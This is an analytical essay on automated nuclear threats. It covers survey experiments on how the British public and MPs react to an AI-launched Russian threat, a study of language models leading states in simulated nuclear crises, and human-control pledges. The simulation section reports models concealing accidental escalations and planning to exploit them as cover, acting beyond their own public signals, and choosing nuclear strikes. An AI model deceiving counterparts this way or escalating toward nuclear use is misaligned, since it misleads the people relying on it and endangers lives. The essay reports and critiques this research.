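In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) studied how the targets of an automated nuclear threat react to it. In three experiments, they told British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) that Russia had threatened to use nuclear weapons, and varied whether the launch would be automatic. They found that automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs. MPs were still less willing to defy the threat when the launch would be automatic.

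### A threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and that Russia has not.

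In the ordinary version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a weapon if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the launch system was on.

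| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Text says who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |

After Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence about the final decision because a real system might include an override and because the stark contrast between Putin and a computer might have exaggerated the effect. They showed MPs both threats because the sample was small. Comparing each MP's two answers removes differences between MPs, so it can detect smaller effects.

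Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. The first question corresponds closely to conditional risk and the second to baseline risk. Participants also said whether they would support Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

### What the public believed

In Study 1, people who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use after a NATO intervention 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read the ordinary one, and the chance of mistaken use more than 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the ordinary one.

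Automation seems to have strengthened existing opposition more than it changed people's minds. Support for crossing the line was about 42 per cent in one group and 47 per cent in the other. With roughly 400 people in each group, a five-point difference would arise by chance about one time in six. The nine-point difference in strong opposition would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because strong opposition is the answer that differed most between the groups.

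Making the threat explicitly nuclear also had a large effect. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a vaguer threat that all participants read first, in which Putin warned NATO not to intervene but did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35 per cent of the public in Study 1 thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After one of the two explicit threats, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

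Study 2 confirmed that automation made the threat more believable and raised the perceived risk of a mistake. People were again more opposed to crossing the line when the threat was automated, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new wording may have weakened the effect by not ruling out that Putin could stop the launch. The difference between the two studies' results may also be due to chance, because the same underlying effect can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant result.

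### More opposition without a wider gap

In the worked model, only the gap between conditional and baseline risk deters a rival from crossing the line. Study 1 participants thought automation raised both risks by about the same amount, so on average the gap did not widen and may have narrowed by a point. Under the model, the automated threat should have deterred them no better than the ordinary one, but their opposition grew.

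This is an inference from two averages, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose half of the participants thought the computer would carry out the threat and never misfire, so automation raised only their estimate of conditional risk, by 25 points. Suppose the other half thought it would misfire at random, so automation raised only their estimate of baseline risk, by 26 points. The averages would be similar to the real ones, but the gap would have widened by 25 points for the first group, who would have good reason to become strongly opposed. Schwartz and Horowitz have published their data, so anyone could check this by calculating the gap for each participant.

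Participants may also have thought the question about crossing the line covered only deliberate retaliation, not accidents, but that would explain little. Suppose automation raised the chance of retaliation from 50 to 62 per cent and the chance of an accident from 25 to 38 per cent. If the two are independent and an accident is equally likely whatever NATO does, the total risk from crossing rises from 62.5 to about 76 per cent. Subtracting the accident risk that exists even if NATO does not cross, crossing adds about 38 points of risk with automation and 37.5 without it.

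A better explanation is how long the system would stay on. If NATO stays out, the crisis may end within days and Russia can switch the system off, whereas a war over Estonia could keep it running for weeks. If the chance of a misfire were 1 per cent each day, the total risk would be about 5 per cent over five days and about 26 per cent over 30 days. People who reasoned this way would see the risk of an accident as a reason to back down. The survey question about mistaken use did not specify a time period, so we cannot tell from the answers whether respondents reasoned this way.

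Automation might also have changed how much damage participants expected. Putin threatened to launch "at least one" weapon, and participants may have thought that a computer would be more likely than a person to keep firing. In the model, a larger loss deters as effectively as a larger gap. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask participants how large an attack they expected.

Or people may not compare the two risks. Someone who finds the situation more frightening may want to avoid any provocation, without asking how much safer restraint would make them. Schwartz and Horowitz estimated that the perceived chance of nuclear use accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition. Such estimates depend on strong assumptions, but this one suggests that much of the effect could come from fear, expected damage or something else that the survey did not measure.

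If fear rather than the gap drives decisions, an accident-prone system could deter better than the model predicts. It could also make a rival more willing to strike first, an option the survey did not offer. Automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat from Russia or its support for military spending, which is mild evidence against panic. But the sense of threat was already so high under both explicit threats that it had little room to rise.

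### Beliefs about accident-prone weapons

Other surveys also find that people expect autonomous weapons to make more mistakes than human-controlled ones. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) gave 300 Americans a scenario in which a commander in a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria had to choose between a drone with a remote human pilot and one whose software would select the target. On average, participants put the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents at about 37 per cent for the piloted drone and 55 per cent for the autonomous one.

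Both estimates are probably too high. Rosendorf and colleagues cite data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian. The civilian share of deaths is not the same as the chance of misidentifying a target, but the gap between that share and people's estimates of misidentification is large enough to suggest that they overestimate the danger of drones generally. Their estimates of nuclear accidents may be too high for the same reason, although nobody has a true figure to compare them with.

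People readily change their preferences when they are given a figure for the risk. In the main experiment, with 999 other Americans, only 7 per cent of those given no information about accuracy preferred the autonomous drone. The reported odds imply that this rose to about 13 per cent among people who read that both drones carried the same risk, and to about 60 per cent among those who read that the autonomous drone was slightly safer. A larger safety advantage had little further effect. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

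Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though support for autonomous weapons was higher in China. This suggests that a government could reassure foreign publics by publishing a low error rate, if they believed it. Unlike the participants in these experiments, a rival would have many reasons to suspect the figures.

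People who worry about AI may still want their own armed forces to use it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, the United States and China. Of six military uses of AI, a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least acceptable in every country. But across the six uses together, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some people think their country can't do without a dangerous technology. If so, a rival's automated weapon might increase demand for a similar weapon at home as well as encourage restraint.

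### What Members of Parliament believed

British MPs did not share the public's view that automation made the threat more believable. The figures below come from Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 version, which gives more detail on the MPs than the published article.

| MPs' average answer | Vague threat | Ordinary nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
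| Chance of mistaken use if it does not | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

MPs' estimates of the two risks did not differ significantly between the ordinary and the automated threat, and the gap between the average estimates narrowed slightly, from about 12 points to 11. Yet MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people. Their answers are therefore even harder to reconcile with the model than the public's.

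Even the MPs' estimates are high. They put the chance of a mistaken launch under human control at about 26 per cent, whereas the rival in the worked model would strike first at a much lower probability. The MPs may have meant something looser than a literal probability, or may have chosen a number in the middle of the scale to express worry. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, so professionals also give high estimates.

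Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation alarmed MPs less than the public because MPs understand nuclear deterrence better, although they admit that the average MP is far from an expert. They also think MPs may trust a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it. Kahn and colleagues' cadets similarly trusted an AI adviser when told it had been tested extensively. But the MPs' scenario did not mention testing, and no realistic test could rule out a rare failure in a nuclear crisis. If MPs did rely on such testing, they were overconfident about baseline risk.

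The change in MPs' willingness to cross the line could also be partly due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if automation had no effect, was about 0.02 for the share of supporters and 0.04 for the seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz compared the two threats on three main questions, and if automation had no effect, three independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false positive about 14 per cent of the time.

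MPs read both threats, so they might also have guessed that the researchers expected a different answer for each. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds little evidence of this problem in survey experiments. The answers are also reassuring, because MPs trying to please the researchers would probably have called the automated threat more believable as well.

### Ambiguity

One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer for the MPs' answers is that MPs gave similar best estimates for both threats but felt less sure of their estimate for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is wise even if God probably does not exist, because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. They argue that the loss from backing down over Estonia is limited, while the loss from nuclear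 war might be unlimited.

The comparison with Pascal fails if taken literally. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, any extra risk would be too much, and no MP should have supported defying even the ordinary threat. The argument would not favour backing down either, because MPs thought Russia might launch by mistake even if NATO held back, and a 28 per cent chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 39 per cent chance.

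A milder version of the explanation could still be right, since many people dislike ambiguity even when the possible loss is finite. But ambiguity favours backing down only if it affects the risk from crossing the line more than the risk from holding back. Suppose an MP thinks each risk could be up to 20 points higher than its best estimate, which is 39 per cent for crossing the line and 28 per cent for holding back. The worst cases are then 59 and 48 per cent, and the gap is still 11 points. If the risk from holding back could be only five points higher, its worst case is 33 per cent and the gap grows to 26 points.

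MPs could reasonably have been less sure about the risk from crossing than about the risk from holding back. The system's makers have seen the sort of peacetime traffic it faces while NATO holds back, but nobody has been able to test it under the conditions it would face once NATO attacks. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are evidence against this view, since the machines involved failed when nobody was attacking. The survey asked for one percentage per question, so it did not measure how sure the MPs were. A future survey could ask each MP for the lowest and highest plausible figures for both risks.

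### An easier retreat to defend

The other explanation is that MPs thought voters would forgive them more readily for backing down from an unprecedented automated threat than from an ordinary one. The automation would then serve mainly as an excuse, much as a claim of malfunction gives a government a reason not to retaliate for a stray missile.

There is good evidence that public opinion affects what politicians say about nuclear weapons. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American officials. High public support for a strike made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support also affected whether they believed national leaders would order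 a strike.

However, that experiment concerned the use of nuclear weapons, not retreat from someone else's threat. The British public's answers only partly support this explanation. In Study 1, automation increased strong opposition to crossing the line, so more voters would have supported an MP who backed down. But the MPs read the wording from Study 2, in which automation had no significant effect on the public's willingness to cross. MPs might still have expected voters to be sympathetic, since politicians sometimes misjudge public opinion.

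Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling half of the MPs that Putin had made the threat privately and that voters would never learn of it. If MPs wanted an excuse, automation should not affect answers among these MPs, because they would have nobody to persuade. If they disliked ambiguity, secrecy should make no difference. Without such a test, ambiguity seems somewhat more likely, because the excuse explanation requires MPs to have expected a public reaction that Study 2 did not find. But ambiguity can explain the result only if MPs were less certain about crossing the line than about holding back.

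The importance of rivals judging the risk correctly depends on which explanation is right. If ambiguity drives restraint, a state that makes its system easier to understand could deter rivals less effectively. If leaders want an excuse for restraint, the real risk hardly matters as long as the threat frightens voters enough. This second explanation would not apply to a government determined to defend Estonia.

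### A system that everyone knew was on

These experiments leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is persuading a rival that the system exists. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, and exactly which NATO actions would trigger it. A real government would have to work out both for itself. Participants had to judge only how often the system would err and, in the later studies, whether anybody could stop it.

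Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately gave participants this information so they could compare strong forms of both threats, and they say future research should examine doubt about whether a system is on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they discuss why such doubt would be common. Leaders are reluctant to give up personal control, and no state is likely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, states also have a reason to claim falsely that their systems are automated.

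They think a claim might still be believable if the state was losing a war, or if its ruler was known to distrust the army. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and a successful test would show that the technology worked. Spies might also find evidence. As with Perimeter, though, a rival couldn't learn from any of this whether the system was on at a particular moment.

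Doubt about whether the system was on could remove most of automation's effect on the public. If participants in Study 1 had thought there was an even chance that it was on, and had otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, automation would have raised their estimate of nuclear use by about six points instead of 12.3. With a one-in-ten chance, the increase would have been about one point. The effect could even have been negative if people had taken a doubtful claim of automation as a sign that Putin was bluffing altogether.

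Schwartz and Horowitz are more optimistic about how well a doubtful claim would work. They think a reasonable chance that the system exists might be enough to make a rival consider backing down. Their experiments do not test this, because every participant heard that the system was real. If MPs held back because they disliked ambiguity, doubt about whether the system exists might make them more cautious. But it might also give leaders who want to intervene a reason to dismiss the threat.

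The experiments also provide little evidence about learned systems in particular. The automated version of the threat mentioned artificial intelligence but did not explain how the software worked or whether anybody could inspect it. Participants might have given the same answers about a simple switch connected to a radar. To test whether opacity itself matters, researchers would need to compare a system that follows a short published rule with one trained on data, keeping everything else the same.

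Expert opinion offers little help in judging how a learned system would fail. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI, who disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether it would be visible before it mattered. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, by contrast, intelligence agencies could at least tell everyone that the automated system was switched on.

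## Language models in simulated nuclear crises with hidden accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave his players much less information than Schwartz and Horowitz had given theirs. The players were language models, each leading one of two nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The simulation sometimes made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen. It told that player about the accident, but the opponent saw only the move. The study therefore tests, on a small scale, whether machine-learning systems can judge the danger that other such systems create.

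### How the game worked

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear warheads than State Beta (1,944 to 347), but a smaller army.

On each turn, both models went through the same steps without seeing the other's choices:

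1. Assess the situation, including the opponent's honesty.
2. Forecast the opponent's next action and rate the risk of miscalculation.
3. Issue a public signal of what they intend to do.
4. Choose an action, which need not match the signal.

Both actions then took effect simultaneously. The opponent saw the signal only afterwards, so it could build or damage the sender's reputation but could not warn them about the current turn.

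The models chose from 30 actions that Payne described in words. For his analysis, he also gave each action a number that the models did not see. Complete surrender was −95, all-out conventional war was 100, the first use of a battlefield nuclear weapon was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

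### Accidents that only one side could recognise

An accident could happen whenever a model took an action at or above the level of announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125). The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. An accident always raised the action by one to three steps. There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent).

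This is close to the danger Schelling described, because a state that moves to the nuclear level risks going further than it intends. A model could have used that danger as a threat only by disclosing it to its opponent. Payne prompted the models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none of their messages to opponents described an escalation as unintended.

Some models planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead. Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had made it look willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, predicted that it would hold its territory because an accident had made it seem more reckless than it was. Claude also once raised the concern that an accident had shown how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

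The models hid their accidents, which made poor control look like resolve. An opponent that was misled might back down because it overestimated the other side's willingness to fight, and it would underestimate the chance of another accident.

Opponents mistook accidents for deliberate moves. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

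How serious this error is depends on how often the opponent deliberately exceeds its signals. Suppose accidents push 10 per cent of a rival's nuclear-level moves above its signal, and the rival deliberately exceeds its signal in 10 per cent of the rest. Just over half of the unexpected escalations are then accidents. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signal in 60 per cent of the rest, only about one in six is an accident. Claude often went beyond its signals at high levels of escalation, so GPT-5.2 had some reason to treat Claude's unexpected escalations as deliberate. GPT-5.2 rarely exceeded its signals, so its opponents had more reason to treat its unexpected escalations as possible accidents.

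### How well the models predicted each other

The table shows how far each model's forecasts were from what its opponents did, in points on Payne's scale.

| Forecaster | Average miss | Average miss when it underestimated | Overall tendency | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 172 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 135 | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 179 | 55 too high | 8% |

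How much these misses matter depends on where they fall on Payne's scale, because its steps are uneven. Near the bottom, 85 points separates holding a large military exercise from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, but near the top it is less than the gap between threatening to destroy cities and issuing a final warning. Payne also reports no simple benchmark, such as the accuracy of always predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move.

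The misses in the third column are larger partly because Payne left out forecasts that were exactly right, which the overall averages include. The table has no matching figure for overestimates, so it cannot show that models made bigger mistakes when they underestimated aggression. Accidents explain only a little of the error. If each of the 46 accidents added 200 points to a miss, the average across some 650 forecasts would rise by about 14 points.

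GPT-5.2 tended to be overconfident, repeatedly expecting opponents to be more restrained than they were. Gemini usually expected too much aggression, but when it expected too little, it missed by more than either of the other models. A forecaster that overestimates aggression on average can therefore still fail to predict the most dangerous move.

Claude was hard to predict because its behaviour changed with the stakes. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 points they exceeded its signals 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see its recent signals and actions, and could have learned to treat the signals as a minimum, but Payne found that they did not adapt. A state that has watched a rival's system only in quiet periods could also underestimate how far it will escalate in a crisis.

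### GPT-5.2's last turn against Gemini

The clearest case of overconfidence came in a scenario called Regime Survival. Payne told both players that defeat would destroy their government and gave them 20 turns. By his account, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for the first 18, often doing less than it had signalled. The table shows its last three turns.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | Action it chose | Action carried out |
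|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy battlefield nuclear weapons forward (175) | Same (175) | Same (175) |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional operations (80) | Same (80) |
| 19 | Expanded nuclear campaign (725) | Same (725) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |

On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort (100). It pointed to GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it signalled, and assumed that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. But GPT-5.2 was losing territory, and its private reasoning was about the approaching deadline. It chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule then raised this by three steps, the maximum, to an attack on the capital and cities.

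Gemini's forecast was therefore 900 points too low. It underestimated GPT-5.2's choice by 625 points, and the accident added the other 275. If jumps of one, two and three steps were equally probable, this accident had only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of happening.

Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. The sequence is weak evidence of a plan. The low action on turn 18 could have been a trick or hesitation, and on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had signalled, although Gemini could not see that signal in time for it to help.

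Payne's paper is inconsistent about what GPT-5.2 decided. Four footnotes say it chose all-out nuclear war, either in this game or in another against Gemini, where an accident raised its choice of a final nuclear warning (950) to all-out war. The main text and two later footnotes correctly say it chose the lower actions. If a researcher with complete records can describe an accident as a decision, an opponent without those records can easily do the same.

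The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes three sound objections to the accident rule: accidents could only escalate, they caused two of the three all-out wars, and Payne counted their results among the models' own actions. King's College London told the public in *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had sometimes reached the highest nuclear thresholds, but did not mention accidents. Payne was clearer in his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), writing that all-out war came a couple of times by accident and once by choice.

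### The one deliberate all-out attack

Gemini made that choice on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2, in what is the study's nearest example of panic. Payne had told the players that their opponent might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. Gemini treated these warnings as cover for launch preparations and attacked first.

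Claude responded differently to the same kind of briefing. It noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war the action was meant to prevent. It began by ordering its forces back to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won. The comparison is imperfect because Claude was playing Gemini, which backed down in response to Claude's restraint, while in the other game Gemini faced an opponent already using nuclear weapons. Still, it suggests that a model's response to an alarming estimate depends partly on how reliable it judges the estimate to be.

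### Whether nuclear moves made opponents back down

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. When a model used nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time by one of his counts and 14 per cent (4 of 28) by another. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents and more often provoked escalation.

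The figures do not support such a broad conclusion. Payne does not say how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. If that rate was 10 per cent, nuclear moves were fairly effective, but if it was 40 per cent, they made matters worse. De-escalation is also a better test of compellence than of deterrence. An opponent that would have escalated but stayed where it was had been deterred, yet the figures do not include this as a success.

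The same problem affects Payne's count of 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34, yet their success rates were almost the same. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 damaged its credibility by failing to follow through, and some of its opponents' private reasoning supports him. But the success rates do not show that this made opponents less likely to de-escalate on the following turn.

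### Roles, deadlines and rewards

Payne presents the three models as distinct strategic personalities, but he also assigned personalities to the leaders they played. He told whichever model played Beta that its leader was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Alpha's leader was cautious, intellectual and worried about looking weak. Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool sometimes repeated the wording of Beta's profile. GPT-5.2 also cited the leadership profile when it called Gemini erratic, so that judgement is poor evidence that it inferred Gemini's character from Gemini's behaviour.

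Payne replies that each model played both sides and behaved differently from the others in the same role. This is a good reason to think the models did differ, but it does not show how large the differences would have been without the assigned roles.

The effect of deadlines is similarly hard to isolate. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the deadline scenarios differed in other ways. In Regime Survival, for example, he told players that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

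Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and threats against cities carried their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. These results could reflect the models' training, but one would also expect them from players trying to win under these rules.

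With only 21 games, Payne can identify patterns but, as he says, cannot establish all of them with statistical confidence. Each pair of models played a given scenario only once or twice. In the game that ended on turn 19, a model mistook earlier restraint for a guarantee, but one game can't show how often this happens.

### Whether other games give the same answer

Earlier studies had also found that language models escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in the role of national leaders. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

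Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, in which a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. This insensitivity to the opponent would matter a great deal in a system meant to judge a particular rival.

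Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that the training texts are the cause, because published writing on nuclear strategy contains much about threats and resolve and little about accepting defeat. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

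League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. In a third version, that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson could not tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could settle the question.

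In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay reports less extreme results from simulations of a war over Taiwan and a larger conflict that also involves Russia. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and usually stayed limited. GPT-5.2's choice on turn 19 fits this pattern. But Keay gave his model doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier wargames, so its agreement with human exercises is not fully independent evidence.

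Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 and got almost opposite results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a response to each of 76 written crises. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when it was already winning. In Payne's tournament, where opponents could strike back, GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games but never chose an all-out attack.

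GPT-5.2 seems to respond strongly to the rewards and dangers of the particular game, and a fixed tendency to escalate would be hard to reconcile with these results. A rival that knew which model an adversary used would therefore know little about the risk unless it also knew the goal the adversary had given the model.

A rival might also need to know the model's exact instructions, and no sensor could detect a change in them from outside. In Touchent's game, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning and the prompt was in English. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, and was 37 per cent when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese.

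Even with a perfect copy of the model and its instructions, a rival could only estimate how likely each response was. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the answers. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer all five times for 47 per cent of the crisis questions. For 21 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A rival that ran a copy only a few times could easily miss the nuclear answers, and more runs would help only with crises the rival had thought to simulate.

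## Proposals to let rivals see the risk

No government is likely to give a rival a copy of its command software to test. Most nuclear-armed states have instead promised that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. A rival that believed such a promise would have a partial answer to one of its four questions, whether people can stop the system in time.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

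The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, with none from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the statements varies.

| Who and when | Wording | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Warning, decision and launch |
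| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | Not specified |

Biden and Xi's wording does not cover what happens before the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would not have violated it. The 2022 wording also requires people to take part in assessing the information, but it does not specify how carefully they must check the machine. In March 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called on governments to go further by defining the degree of human control they require and setting clear red lines (SIPRI 2025).

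The American promise has survived a change of government. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select and authorise each target. If the human is "on the loop", the weapon can fire without that person's approval, but the person can step in to stop it. The drones in the earlier example, which launch by themselves and give a crew ninety seconds to call them back, have a human on the loop. A government that keeps a strict in-the-loop promise therefore gives up both this intermediate design for its nuclear weapons and the kind of automated threat that leaves something to chance.

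Russia has been the most reluctant of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The objection has some basis, since the Arms Control Association also finds that states have no agreed definitions. However, the terms Russia opposed also included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which are close to what a rival would need to know to estimate the risk.

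Russia's 2026 statement in its national report to the NPT Review Conference is compatible with Perimeter's automated mode, in which an officer gives the final order. Russia could argue that the statement also covers the automatic mode, because leaders would have made the decisive choice when they switched the system on.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". These states were to inform others about their safeguards voluntarily, and only as far as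 national security allowed.

According to the United Nations, the nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, as the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) pointed out.

The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a resolution that approvingly quoted their own promises. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. If the same reasoning lay behind the nuclear vote, the Americans objected to outside oversight rather than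 to human control. The nuclear resolution also covers the whole command network, parts of which governments automated decades ago. Whatever the reason for the American vote, a rival can learn very little from it about what American software does.

Progress since then has been slight. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The NPT conference ended in May without an agreed document. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over such weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend their meeting, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden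 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

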